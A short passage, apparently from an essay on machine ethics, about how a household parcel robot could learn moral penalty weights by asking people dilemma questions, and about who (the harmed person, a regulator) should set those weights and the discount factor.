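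Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that an agent could pose moral dilemmas to a person and learn from the answers. This would suit a household, because the questions can be concrete. The parcel robot's behaviour on ordinary trips shows only that its penalty should be between 4.1 and 600. The robot could ask whether to take a detour of 50 extra steps to avoid waking the sleeper, then ask about a longer or shorter detour depending on the answer. If the answers are consistent, three questions are enough to determine the penalty to within a factor of two.

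The person who bears the harm should set the penalty, so the sleeper has a better claim to set the bedroom penalty than the person waiting for the parcel. Visitors cannot take part in setting the weights, and an owner should not be free to lower the weight that protects them from injury. For such norms, a regulator or a published standard would be a better authority than the household or the manufacturer. That authority would have to specify the discount factor as well as the weights, since changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 is enough to make permanent damage to the robot outweigh a brief injury to a person.
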